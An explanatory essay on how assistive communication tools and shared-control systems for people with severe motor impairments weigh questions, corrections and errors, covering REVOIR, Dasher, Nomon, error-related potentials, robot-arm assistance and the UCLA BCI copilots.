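Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries. A typical query is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, simulated the user and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The information-gain version works like REVOIR but rewards lower uncertainty instead of a better answer.

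| Method | Questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | not allowed | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | not allowed | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | not allowed | 0.553 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.06 | not allowed | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
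| Information gain, largest word budget | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |

Without corrections, the information-gain version asked nine questions and did no better than REVOIR, which asked two. It kept asking questions that reduced its uncertainty but no longer improved the answer.

The scores span a narrow range. Even a model that paraphrased the correct answer scored only 0.619. At the largest budget, REVOIR asked 3.6 more questions but raised its score by just 0.016, a gain that would rarely justify the effort of answering for someone who types by gaze. A rival method that took a majority vote among 20 samples of the model's reasoning scored slightly higher than REVOIR with about as many questions, but it processed more than three times as much text.

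Allowing corrections made REVOIR ask fewer questions. At the largest budget, its total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.57 to 3.85, while the other methods' totals rose. At the smallest budget, REVOIR asked half as many questions, but the corrections raised its total from 1.94 to 2.24. These totals treat a correction and an answer as equal effort. That may be fair for someone at a keyboard, but an AAC user can answer a list with one selection and may have to type a correction letter by letter. With realistic estimates of effort, REVOIR might ask more and rely on corrections less.

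### REVOIR in a simulated kitchen

The other test used ADAPT, a text simulation of a household in which an assistant prepares meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences the result satisfies. The ranges below cover both users whose profiles were available beforehand and users new to the system.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
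|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 51–52% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without example users | 50–52% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Model told the preferences | 66% | 0 |

With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56% figure is the better guide to performance with a new user, because the prompt that produced the 59% figure included the test users' profiles. REVOIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the earlier methods could ask along the way.

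REVOIR's value-of-information rule may not be the main reason for its results, since such a rule can't compensate for a poor representation of what the person wants. REVOIR did best when it estimated the probability of each preference separately. When it instead weighed a handful of complete preference sets and had no example users, it satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, about the same as an ordinary prompted model that also asked about two questions. Estimating each preference separately raised this to around 50% with no more questions. The researchers did not give the other methods these separate estimates, so the test can't show how much the rule and the estimates each contribute.

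### One step ahead, with simulated users

REVOIR looks only one step ahead: it values each question as if it will act as soon as it has the answer. For the man whose BCI misread 30% of his replies, one question could not change the assistant's action, but two could. REVOIR would give the first question a value of zero and would not ask it. Looking further ahead would solve this, but the number of possible conversations multiplies with every step. REVOIR already processed four to eight times as much text per conversation as a simple prompted model, and any delay this causes adds to the burden on someone waiting for their turn.

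No real users took part in either experiment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user answer a fifth of the questions dismissively, with replies such as "I don't remember exactly", and REVOIR still performed well. They also had nine people judge conversations from the question-answering test. The simulator's verdict matched the human one on 72 of 89 answers, but the simulator had accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people found unsatisfactory. An assistant tuned on such a simulator could learn to stop asking too soon. The dismissive replies are at best a rough substitute for fatigue, and neither test included anything like a misread blink.

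### Can effort and harm share a scale?

The calculations in this section measure everything, including harm, in seconds. But no number of seconds seems equivalent to the harm of telling a doctor to stop a treatment that the patient wants to continue, and a designer who picks a number anyway is making a decision that belongs to the patient.

An assistant makes this trade-off even if nobody specifies the number. If it asks a three-second question whenever it is less than 95% sure, it treats a mistake as being as bad as losing 60 seconds (3 divided by 0.05). Horvitz makes the same point about thresholds that people set directly. LookOut let users enter either their own utilities or just the two probabilities at which it should start asking and start acting.

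An AAC user would not need to give an exact value for L either. In the example with the guess, the letter and the list, she would only need to indicate whether L is below 16 seconds, between 16 and 90, or above 90. She could choose one setting for family chat and another for medical messages, and change them when she is tired. Managing these settings still takes some effort, and she may not foresee which mistakes will matter. They also work as intended only if the assistant is not overconfident.

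For the most serious actions, a fixed rule can replace the calculation. Hossain and colleagues keep their limit on unsafe responses separate from the quantity their system maximises, so nothing it learns about a user's preferences can loosen the limit. An AAC assistant could likewise require explicit confirmation before sending money or cancelling care, however likely it was that the user wanted this. Unlike with Hossain and colleagues' limit, users should be able to change this rule, since people who can speak don't need a designer's permission to act quickly.

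Fixed confirmation rules produce needless questions when the intent is already obvious, so they suit a short list of rare acts. A spoken sentence is irreversible too, but confirming every sentence would slow conversation badly. Confirmation also gives less protection when the signal is unreliable. If the channel misreads 30% of answers, a single confirmation lets through 30% of the acts the person tried to refuse. Requiring two confirmations reduces that to 9%, but then a genuine "yes" succeeds only 49% of the time.

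Waiting can do irreversible harm as well. If someone on a ventilator types "air", an assistant that waits for her to confirm before raising an alarm may raise it too late. For that request, the assistant should instead call for help at once and let her cancel.

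## Questions and corrections that take little effort to answer

The decision rule depends on how much effort it takes to answer a question or correct a mistake, and a designer can reduce both. Rephrasing a question can make it easier to answer, and a good undo key makes a mistake easier to correct. The same reasoning applies to ordinary typing, because each selection answers a question about which letter comes next.

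### Bits per second

One way to compare questions is to divide the information in the answer by the effort of giving it. Choosing among n equally likely options provides log₂ n bits, so a yes/no answer provides at most one bit and a choice among eight provides three. Unreliable answers provide less. If a fraction ε of yes/no answers come out wrong, the errors take away

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

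bits. At an error rate of 10%, that leaves 0.53 bits out of one.

Suppose the woman's assistant assigns equal probability to 20 requests. It can ask a yes/no question that splits them into two groups of ten, show a list of five categories with four requests in each, or ask "What do you need?" and let her type a six-letter word. The table assumes that she takes 3 seconds to answer yes or no, 7 to choose from the list and 4 to type each letter. The list and typing times are close to those of the man who tried SpeakFaster in the lab. The table also assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, with all the wrong answers equally likely.

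| Question | Seconds | Bits if always right | Bits with 10% errors | Bits per second with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 3 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| List of five | 7 | 2.32 | 1.65 | 0.24 |
| Open question | 24 | 4.32 | 3.43 | 0.14 |

The list does best here, but not by much. Five options on a screen are smaller and closer together than two, so a drifting eye tracker will select the wrong one more often. If 30% of her list selections were wrong, the list would provide only 0.12 bits per second and the yes/no question would be better. The open question does badly because 20 possibilities are too few to justify typing a whole word. With 1,000 equally likely requests, the same six letters would provide 0.35 bits per second, more than either alternative. Open questions therefore work better at the start of an exchange, when she could want almost anything, and lists work better later.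 Of the three, only an open question lets her ask for something the assistant hasn't thought of.

Measuring answers in bits works well for spelling, where any letter may matter. It works less well for choosing between actions because, as described earlier, an answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the assistant does.

### Dasher

People write in a program called Dasher by steering toward the letters they want. The screen shows a column of boxes in alphabetical order, one for each possible next letter, with bigger boxes for likelier letters. When the person looks at a box, the view zooms into it and reveals boxes for the letter after that. A letter is entered when its box crosses the middle of the screen. Looking to the left of the middle zooms back out and erases letters. An unlikely letter's box may be too small to see at first, but the alphabetical order shows where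 to look for it, so Dasher can produce any text.

The size of each box is proportional to its letter's probability under a language model. A letter with probability 1/2 fills the view after the picture doubles in size once, which corresponds to one bit, and a letter with probability 1/32 needs five doublings. So at a steady zoom, predictable text takes less time to enter than surprising text.

Early tests of Dasher were small, and some of the participants were its developers. In *An Evaluation of Dasher with a High-Performance Language Model*, Rough, Vertanen and Kristensson compared it with an ordinary gaze keyboard in two controlled experiments. They gave Dasher a language model built from 94 million sentences tweeted from phones. In the first experiment, nine students used both methods for nine sessions of ten minutes each, with the keyboard's dwell time fixed at one second. By the last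 session they wrote 12.4 words a minute with Dasher and 6.0 with the keyboard. They also rated Dasher as less physically and mentally demanding and less frustrating, although the overall workload scores did not differ significantly.

In the second experiment, 12 other people had longer sessions and could shorten the dwell time after the fifth session. They reached 14.2 words a minute with Dasher and 7.0 with the keyboard, with error rates of 3.3% and 4.0%. The language model's average uncertainty about test sentences of this kind was about 2.1 bits per character, so these speeds correspond to roughly 2.5 and 1.2 bits per second.

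The doubling of speed may overstate Dasher's advantage. Rough and colleagues describe no word prediction on the keyboard, so Dasher's language model may account for part of the difference. Only two of their participants tried a dwell time under 500 milliseconds. Novices in the adjustable-dwell experiment by Majaranta, Ahola and Špakov used dwell times well below that and typed faster than these Dasher users, though with different text. Rough and colleagues' participants were all at a university, none is described as having a motor impairment, and the first experiment excluded three people whose eyes the tracker could not follow.

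One participant steered with the zoom speed set to more than 6 bits per second and still wrote more slowly than average. Several found mistakes hard to undo because they had to zoom out and work out where to return.

### Nomon

Someone who can't steer with their eyes can still give graded evidence through the timing of each press of a single switch. Nomon, introduced in *Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch* (Broderick, 2009), puts a small clock beside every letter and suggested word. All the hands turn at the same speed but point in different directions. The person watches only the clock beside the option they want and presses the switch when its hand passes noon. The hands then jump to new positions, and the person keeps pressing at noon until Nomon selects the option.

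Nomon learns how early or late the person tends to press and how much their timing varies. It applies Bayes' rule after each press, with a language model supplying the prior, and selects an option once its probability is high enough. In a simplified example, each press multiplies the odds of the intended letter by 20 and the threshold is 95%. A letter that starts at 60% passes the threshold after one press, while a letter that starts at 0.1% needs four. If the person's timing is less precise and each press multiplies the odds by only five, the same letters need two and seven presses, respectively.

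Row-column scanning always takes two presses, and one mistimed press picks the wrong row or column. In Nomon, a person who mistimes a press usually just has to press again.

*A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues, 2022) compared Nomon with scanning over ten sessions. The 13 participants had no motor impairment, so the researchers had them "press" by leaning in front of a webcam, which slowed their reactions to about a second. Participants typed 3.1 words a minute with Nomon and 2.7 with scanning, a gain of 15%. When they chose among 60 pictures without a language model, the gain was 36%. Each choice among 60 equally likely pictures provides 5.9 bits, so the two methods can be compared in bits per second and per press.

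| Choosing pictures | Nomon | Row-column scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Selections per minute | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Presses per selection | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Bits per second | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Bits per press | 1.7 | 2.7 |

A designer who measured only speed would miss that Nomon is better for someone who finds waiting the main burden, while scanning is better for someone who finds each press exhausting.

Bonaker, Nel and colleagues (2023) got more mixed results in *A Usability Study of Nomon*, which tested seven people with motor impairments. Of the six who did the picture task, four were faster with Nomon than with scanning and two were about as fast with either. All six needed more presses with Nomon, an average of 1.18 more per selection. In text entry, one person was faster with Nomon, two were faster with scanning and three showed little difference. Six of the seven still preferred Nomon. One woman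 waited an average of 2.8 seconds between presses with Nomon and 6.0 with scanning, which may explain why some people felt faster with Nomon even when they weren't. The man who preferred scanning was frustrated that Nomon took about four presses per selection, but he also called the waiting in scanning "boring".

### A partner reading out letters

Partner-assisted scanning needs no equipment. A partner reads out groups of letters until the person signals at the right one, then reads out the letters in that group until the person signals again. *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface* describes a Norwegian man with ALS who normally chose a group by looking at it on a letter board, then twitched his left eyebrow when his carer reached the right letter. When he was too tired to control his eyes, the carer also pointed to the groups one by one,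 so that he could choose the group with his eyebrow too.

This flexibility makes partner-assisted scanning slow. *Low-Tech, Eye-Movement-Accessible AAC and Typical Adults* (Swift, 2012) timed seven pairs of adults without disabilities. Scanning took them 12.0 seconds per letter, or about one word a minute. Two boards on which people select letters by looking were faster. EyeLink, which needs one look per letter, took 8.0 seconds, and E-tran, which needs two, took 8.6. In *Study of 3 Low Tech Communication Methods* (Roman, Quach and colleagues, 2010), EyeLink was also the fastest method and the favourite among 15 people with ALS and their partners. Yet the 343 speech-language pathologists and assistive technology specialists surveyed by Roman and colleagues were most likely to know and use partner-assisted scanning, and least likely to know and use EyeLink. The researchers suggest that scanning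 is popular because anyone can improvise it and because it works even when the person can't aim their eyes.

A familiar partner can probably do better than these timings. Swift's word lists were unpredictable so that partners could not guess, but in conversation a relative often says the whole word after two or three letters. A relative can also see that someone is tired and switch to simpler questions, while software would have to infer tiredness from slower or less accurate presses.

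### Choosing the next question

A good partner doesn't read out the letters in the same order every time. Bayesian experimental design is the mathematical version of this skill, and here it means asking the question with the highest expected information gain. For a yes/no question with error rate ε, where p is the probability that the true answer is yes, that gain is:

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

The first term is the uncertainty about which answer will arrive, and the second is the part of that uncertainty caused by errors. The gain is greatest when p is 1/2. With a 10% error rate, a question that splits the possibilities evenly provides 0.53 bits, while "Is it the window?" provides only 0.21 bits if the window has a 10% chance of being what the person wants.

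Grand, Pepe and colleagues tested this method in a version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025). One player has to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid and may ask a partner who can see them up to 15 yes/no questions. The researchers' software kept a sample of ship layouts that fitted the evidence so far. A language model proposed several questions and translated each into a short program, which the software ran on every sampled layout to see how often the answer would be yes.

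An assistant wastes a person's effort if it asks good questions but makes poor use of the answers. When the small model Llama-4-Scout chose its own questions, 18.5% of them could not have given it any new information. Selecting the most informative of its proposed questions cut this to 0.2%. But better questions raised the scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hitting ships without wasting shots. Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 only when the software also used the sampled layouts to aim each shot and to decide whether to ask or shoot. It then beat the human players in about four out of five comparisons on the same boards.

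The question that would yield the most information may be the wrong one to ask an AAC user. "Is it the window, the fan, your tea or the letter from the bank?" might split the possibilities evenly, but the person has to keep four things in mind to answer it. Grand and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer questions whose answers are easy to interpret, but their method treats every question as equally hard. Dividing each question's information gain by the seconds it takes to answer would correct for this. They also assumed a fixed error rate, but suggest estimating it for each partner.

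### Combining and postponing questions

Each question interrupts the person and makes them find their place on the screen again, so combining two can save effort. Suppose the assistant needs to know which of two windows the woman means and whether to open it fully or slightly. Two separate questions might take her 3 seconds each, plus a pause between them, while one list of the four combinations might take 5 seconds. Combining doesn't help when the first answer could make the second question pointless. For example, if she may want the window closed, adding options for how wide to open it gives her more to read.

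Postponing a question helps when later input is likely to answer it. In the Battleship games, people and the strongest model asked about eight questions and kept some for later, while weaker models used nearly all 15, mostly at the start. The same idea could reduce the number of presses in Nomon, which currently needs enough evidence to choose each letter before moving on. In their 2022 evaluation, Bonaker and colleagues suggest that it could leave all the letters uncertain until the end of a word, as a phone's autocorrect does. The rest of "window" would then resolve an ambiguous first letter, and predictable words might need only one press per letter. They had not built this, and they point out that people would still need a way to mark the end of a word, fix errors and enter unusual words with the same single switch.

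An assistant can put off resolving an ambiguity only until it needs the answer. For example, it can leave the spelling of a name open while the person finishes a sentence, but it has to establish which medicine they mean before the carer leaves for the pharmacy.

### Undo and brain responses to mistakes

The way a person makes corrections also affects how much effort they take. If someone picks the suggestion "anything" by mistake, removing the letters with a backspace key takes eight selections, while an undo key that reverses the last selection takes one. Participants in the 2022 Nomon study suggested giving the undo clock a higher prior probability, so that selecting it would take fewer presses. For longer text, SpeakFaster lets the person replace one wrong word without retyping the rest.

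The least tiring correction would require no deliberate action. When people notice that a machine has misread them, electrodes on the scalp can pick up an error-related potential. This is a brief dip in voltage about a quarter of a second after the wrong output appears, followed by a larger rise. Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012), in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, added a detector for this response to a brain-controlled speller. The speller shows its choice for one second. If the detector finds an error response, a red X appears and the speller repeats the question. Otherwise it accepts the choice.

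The detector classified 89.1% of responses correctly in 11 participants, who spelled 49% faster on average. Schmidt and colleagues had tuned it to give false alarms on at most 5% of correct choices, since each false alarm makes the person repeat a correct selection. They had also set the speller to run fast enough that its accuracy was just above 70%, which left many errors to catch. The participants with the least accurate spelling gained the most.

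An error detector is much less useful when errors are rare. *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, a study of people steering a robot, reports that the software caught 70.0% of errors and raised no alarm in 86.8% of error-free trials. A speller's detector with the same rates would wrongly flag about 13 of every 100 correct selections, so if errors were rare, most of its alarms would be false.

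| Speller's error rate | Errors caught | Correct selections cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 9 |
| 3% | 2 | 13 |

In the second row, the detector cancels six correct selections for every error it catches. In that case, the speller should use Bayes' rule to combine the brain response with the probability it had already assigned to the letter, rather than cancel the letter whenever the detector reports an error.

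People who need such spellers may also benefit less from automatic correction. According to the review *Errare machinale est*, it added 0.37 bits per trial for six people with motor disabilities, five of whom had ALS, about half the 0.73 bits it added for able-bodied people of similar age. *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials* reports that the error signal was weaker relative to noise in people with spinal cord injuries, and notes that few online tests have involved people with severe impairments. A detector also can't help with mistakes the person doesn't notice.

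### Acting first and accepting a correction

An assistant should ask fewer questions when its mistakes are easier to correct. In the window example, a wrong guess wasted 16 seconds, so asking a 3-second question was better than acting whenever the assistant was less than 81% sure. If the woman can reverse the motor in 4 seconds with a single "other way" button, that threshold drops to 25%. The assistant then no longer needs to ask when the only choice is between open and closed, because the likelier option always has at least a 50% chance.

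This works for a window because reversing the motor undoes nearly all the harm. She can delete a spoken sentence from the screen, but the listener has heard it and may already be answering. To correct it, she has to interrupt, say that the device got it wrong and give the right sentence, all at a few words a minute. Some listeners will remember the first version anyway. For a bank transfer or a dose of medicine, a correction may come too late to prevent the harm, so an easy undo key doesn't justify the assistant acting first.

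A delay can make such acts reversible for a few seconds. The device shows the sentence or payment, starts a countdown and goes ahead unless she stops it. The countdown must give her time to read the text and select "stop", which could take a slow gaze typist well over five seconds. A one-second display was enough in the brain-controlled speller only because the error response arrives within half a second. In conversation, a six-second delay before each of ten sentences adds a minute of silence, and listeners tend to fill silences. A "speak now" button would let her skip the wait when she is sure. Longer delays make more sense for payments and written messages than for conversation.

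### Silence when objecting is tiring

People sometimes stay silent because objecting is too much work, but a countdown treats silence as consent, as does any assistant that acts first and waits for a complaint. One woman in the 2023 Nomon study, who has cerebral palsy, gets acid reflux when she concentrates on pressing precisely, and the reflux leads to more accidental presses. She told Bonaker and colleagues that she had often chosen not to correct errors in the picture task. On average, 7% of her final output was wrong with Nomon and 10% with scanning. A program that assumed she meant every picture she left uncorrected would have accepted many errors that she knew about.

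By Bayes' rule, such silence can be weak evidence that a guess was right. Suppose 70% of an assistant's guesses are right and the woman who types with her eyes never objects to a right one. In the morning she objects to 90% of the wrong ones, so if she says nothing, the chance that the guess was right rises to 96%. By evening she objects to only 30% of the wrong ones, so her silence raises the chance only to 77%.

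| Over 100 guesses | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Right guesses she lets stand | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong guesses she lets stand | 3 | 21 |
| Apparent success rate | 73% | 91% |

The assistant appears to improve as she gets tired. If it learns from the guesses she leaves uncorrected, nearly a quarter of its evening examples will be wrong, and it may then ask fewer questions in the evening, when its guesses most need checking. REVOIR's calculation has a related weakness because it assumes that people will correct wrong guesses.

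Frisch and colleagues suggest that people may accept longer predictions more readily as they tire, and that an adaptive AAC system could offer more of them. This would save effort, but an assistant that took each acceptance as approval would gradually say more on weaker evidence of what the person wants. They also suggest that software could rely less on its language model when the person makes many corrections. That works only while the person has the energy to correct it, so a fall in corrections late in the day shouldn't by itself lead the software to rely on the model more.

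An assistant could estimate how often a person's silence means a guess was right by asking her, when she is rested, to check a few of the guesses she let stand. If she says that a fifth of the sentences from the evening were wrong, the assistant should give her evening silence correspondingly less weight as a sign of agreement. It can also make objecting as easy as accepting by making the "no" button as large and as close as the "yes" button.

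## Sharing control of a cursor or robot arm

In shared control, a person and a machine jointly steer a cursor, robot arm or other device. A countdown gives a person time to stop a sentence or a payment, but a robot arm is always doing something, even if only staying still, so it offers no such pause. The machine has to act while several goals are still possible, because if it waits until it is sure, the person may already have done most of the work.

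A robot hand can move in three directions and turn in three ways, but the joystick of an assistive arm often controls only two of these six movements at a time, so the person has to keep pressing a button to switch between them. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews showing that people who use such arms generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort.

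Unlike a spoken sentence, a small movement is easy to reverse, so the machine can act on weaker evidence.

### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat assistance as a mixture of two commands. The machine predicts the person's goal, works out how it would move there itself, and combines that movement with the person's:

movement = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

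Each command is a speed and direction. When α is 0 the person steers alone, and when it is 1 the machine does. Usually α rises with the machine's confidence in its prediction. In their experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa based confidence on distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cutoff beyond which confidence is zero. Many other techniques are special cases of blending. For example, a machine that takes over completely once its confidence is high enough has an α that jumps from 0 to 1.

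Blending is simple and quick to compute, but the average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the person steers a robot arm left around a vase while the machine steers it right, an equal blend sends the arm straight into the vase.

### Acting for several goals at once

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, do without a single predicted goal. Their system keeps a belief over all the goals, which it updates from the person's joystick movements by inverse planning, as in the wheelchair example. It then looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost:

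Q(a) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

In this formula, b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the robot's current position and u is the person's command. Q_g is the cost of making movement a now, then taking the best route to g. This is the same expected-cost rule used to decide whether to ask, applied up to 50 times a second.

Computing an exact solution is impractical because it would have to account for everything the machine might learn later. Javdani and colleagues instead assume that the goal will become known right after the next movement, an approximation called hindsight optimization. Under that assumption, asking the person a question gains nothing, because the goal is about to become known anyway. The assumption is reasonable for someone who moves a joystick continuously, but much less so for someone using a single switch, since many movements may pass before any new evidence arrives.

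### A cup and a glass

Suppose a man is steering a robot hand towards either a cup or a glass. The cup and glass are 20 cm apart, and the hand starts 40 cm from the midpoint between them, about 41 cm from each. The cost function is the distance left to travel.

To find the best direction, the one that reduces the expected distance fastest, we draw an arrow of length 1 from the hand towards each object, multiply each arrow by the probability of its object, and add them. The sum points in that direction, and its length is how much the expected distance falls per centimetre moved. For blending, we set the cutoff D to 30 cm.

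| Position of the hand | Probability of the cup | Machine's share when blending | Expected saving per centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 0 | 0.97 cm, straight ahead |
| At the start | 90% | 0 | 0.99 cm, mostly towards the cup |
| Midway between the objects | 60% | 0.67, towards the cup | 0.2 cm, towards the cup |
| Midway between the objects | 90% | 0.67, towards the cup | 0.8 cm, towards the cup |

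At the start, moving forward helps whichever object he wants, so the expected-cost method can help immediately, while blending leaves all the steering to him until the hand is within 30 cm of an object. Midway between the objects, moving towards the cup takes the hand the same distance away from the glass. The expected-cost method then barely moves the hand unless one object is clearly more likely, but blending gives the machine two-thirds of the control just because an object is near.

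Now suppose he pushes at full speed towards the glass while the machine's estimate for the cup is still 60%. With blending, the hand moves towards the cup at a third of full speed. Javdani and colleagues' system adds its own movement to the person's, so if its speed matches the expected saving, the hand moves towards the glass at 0.8 of full speed. His push should soon make the glass more probable under either method, but with blending the hand moves the wrong way at first. Basing α on the probabilities instead of the distance would prevent this, but it would provide no help at the start, when neither object is more likely.

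The missing help mattered in a feeding experiment by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, in which 23 able-bodied people used a joystick to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The blending method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level required to help, and it helped for only 31% of the time. Before it started helping, people had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. The expected-cost method was significantly faster than steering without help, but blending was not.

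### The UCLA copilots

Brain signals recorded through the scalp are a much noisier input than a joystick. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried to compensate for this with two AI "copilots". They first described them in a 2024 preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in September 2025 as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*.

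Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one man whose legs are paralysed by a spinal cord injury. Each wore a cap with 64 electrodes. To steer left, right or up, the man tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, and to steer down he stayed still. The others actually moved their hands or feet. A neural network learned to distinguish the four patterns of brain activity. A Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then turned the network's output into a smooth velocity. The filter kept adapting as the signals drifted.

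Eye movements also produce electrical signals at the scalp, and people look where they want the cursor to go, so a decoder could learn to follow the eyes. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues trained theirs on a task in which the instruction "left leg" might appear at any of eight places on the screen, so that gaze did not predict the right answer. After training, the features that the network passed to the filter did not indicate where the target had been.

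The two copilots had different information and did different jobs.

| | Cursor copilot | Arm copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Nine fixed positions, supplied in advance | Blocks and crosses located by a camera |
| The target the person had to reach | Not supplied | Not used |
| Evidence about the person's goal | Cursor's path and decoded velocity | Distance from the robot hand to each block or cross |
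| Help | A pull on the cursor at every step | Automatic grasping and releasing |

The cursor copilot gave each of the nine positions a "charge" between 0 and 1, and each position pulled on the cursor more strongly the higher its charge and the nearer the cursor. The system then combined the pulls with the person's signal:

cursor velocity = 0.6 × decoded velocity + 0.3 × copilot's velocity

This is a form of blending because the weights are fixed, but several goals can pull on the cursor at once, as in the expected-cost method. The copilot was trained to set the charges using simulated brain signals, with a reward for moving the cursor towards the right target.

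The arm copilot was simpler. It picked up a block when the robot hand came within 2.54 cm of it, and put the block down when the hand then came within 2.54 cm of a cross. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a news release from UCLA's Samueli engineering school, describes the AI as inferring what users intended, which for the arm meant applying this distance threshold.

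### Results with the copilots

In the cursor task, participants had to move the cursor to one of eight targets around a circle and hold it there for half a second. With the copilot, the man with paralysis hit 3.9 times as many targets a minute, according to the published abstract, which Special Education Today quotes. The preprint's figures were 4.3 times for him and 2.3 times for the other three participants.

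The arm task was to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order. With the copilot, the man took about six and a half minutes and put 93% of his blocks in the right place. UCLA Samueli reports that he could not complete the task without it. The journal article's supplement gives results without the copilot only for a simpler task, moving one named block to one named cross. He succeeded in none of 32 attempts alone and 10 of 32 with the copilot, while the other participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 alone and 63 of 80 with it.

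To grasp an object "alone", the participant had to keep the hand within a small area for four seconds, which is hard with a noisy signal. He might have succeeded on some attempts with an easier trigger, such as a button, since his arms are not paralysed.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the study included only one patient and that its tasks did not imitate daily life. The researchers also continued only with people whose brain signals they could decode, which ruled out two others with paralysed legs after a single day of testing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people with ALS might not produce clear enough signals either, because the disease kills the neurons that control movement.

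### How much came from the person

A higher hit rate with a copilot doesn't show how much the person contributed. A copilot that ignored the person and went straight to the right target would score highest. Neither UCLA copilot could do that, because neither used the instruction about where to go. But a copilot that has only the list of possible targets can still hit the right one sometimes without the person's help.

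In the cursor task, resting on a wrong target did not end the attempt. Suppose random signals, together with the copilot's pull, brought the cursor to rest on a target every four seconds, or six times in the 24 seconds allowed. If each of the eight targets were equally likely each time, the cursor would reach the right one in 55% of attempts without any input from the person. If the first wrong target ended the attempt, the figure would be 12.5%.

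A tester can measure how much the person contributes by feeding the system random signals or, better, brain recordings from unrelated attempts with the copilot on, then comparing that score with the score from the person's live signals. The preprint reports no such test, but other results suggest that the difference would be large. In earlier sessions without a copilot, the man reached a median of 88% of targets, although those targets were larger. With the copilot, the paths to the target also became straighter, which random wandering would not produce.

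The copilot helped most after the cursor reached the target. It cut the median time between first touching the target and finally settling on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, but did not significantly shorten the time before the first touch. The people seem to have done most of the steering, while the copilot kept the cursor from sliding off the target.

The simpler arm task is better evidence of the man's contribution because a wrong block or cross counted as a failure. He chose which block to move and where, and the copilot grasped and released it. Random choices of block and cross would be right about twice in 32 attempts, and the man was right ten times. This baseline is rough because random steering might favour some blocks over others, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

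### Missing input, missing goals and changes of mind

Another useful test is to have the person do nothing. Without any joystick input, the arm in Javdani and colleagues' system moves to the position with the lowest expected cost. This may help a person who is about to reach for something, but it may alarm someone who is only resting. With the UCLA decoder, staying still was the man's command for "down", so he had no way to signal that he wanted nothing. If he relaxed, the decoder could keep moving the robot hand, and the copilot would pick up any block the hand came close to.

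A tester should also include a goal missing from the machine's list. If the man wanted to hold the cursor halfway between two of the nine positions, any drift toward one of them would strengthen its pull. He might do worse with the copilot than without it. Lee and colleagues say that for tasks without set goals, such as free drawing, the system becomes an ordinary BCI. Something still has to detect that such a task has begun. Bobu and colleagues' check for input that fits none of the listed objectives might do this.

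A goal's position on the list can also be slightly wrong. In the feeding experiment, the camera sometimes gave the wrong location for a bite, and the expected-cost method kept moving the fork back there while the person tried to correct it. This may be why the method was only slightly more successful than full automation, and not significantly so, even though the person could steer.

Both of Javdani and colleagues' papers assume that the goal stays the same throughout a movement. A person who changes their mind therefore first has to cancel out the evidence for the old goal, as with the wheelchair. A tester can measure this burden by changing the instruction halfway through a movement and comparing how long the person takes to switch with and without help.

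The two UCLA copilots would probably respond differently to that test. The cursor copilot's network uses the path so far, so it might keep pulling toward the old target for a while after the user changes his mind. The arm copilot uses only distance, so it would not resist a change of direction. But it would grasp an unwanted block that the hand passed over, and the man would have to carry the block back before continuing.

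### Sense of control

In a 2015 study, Javdani and colleagues asked ten people with experience in robotics to pick up objects using both blending and the expected-cost method. With the expected-cost method, participants were faster and moved the joysticks less, but they felt less in control. One said of it, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." Participants tended to prefer blending, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their ratings of whether the robot had done what they wanted differed less between the two methods, so some participants apparently got the movement they wanted without feeling that they had made it.

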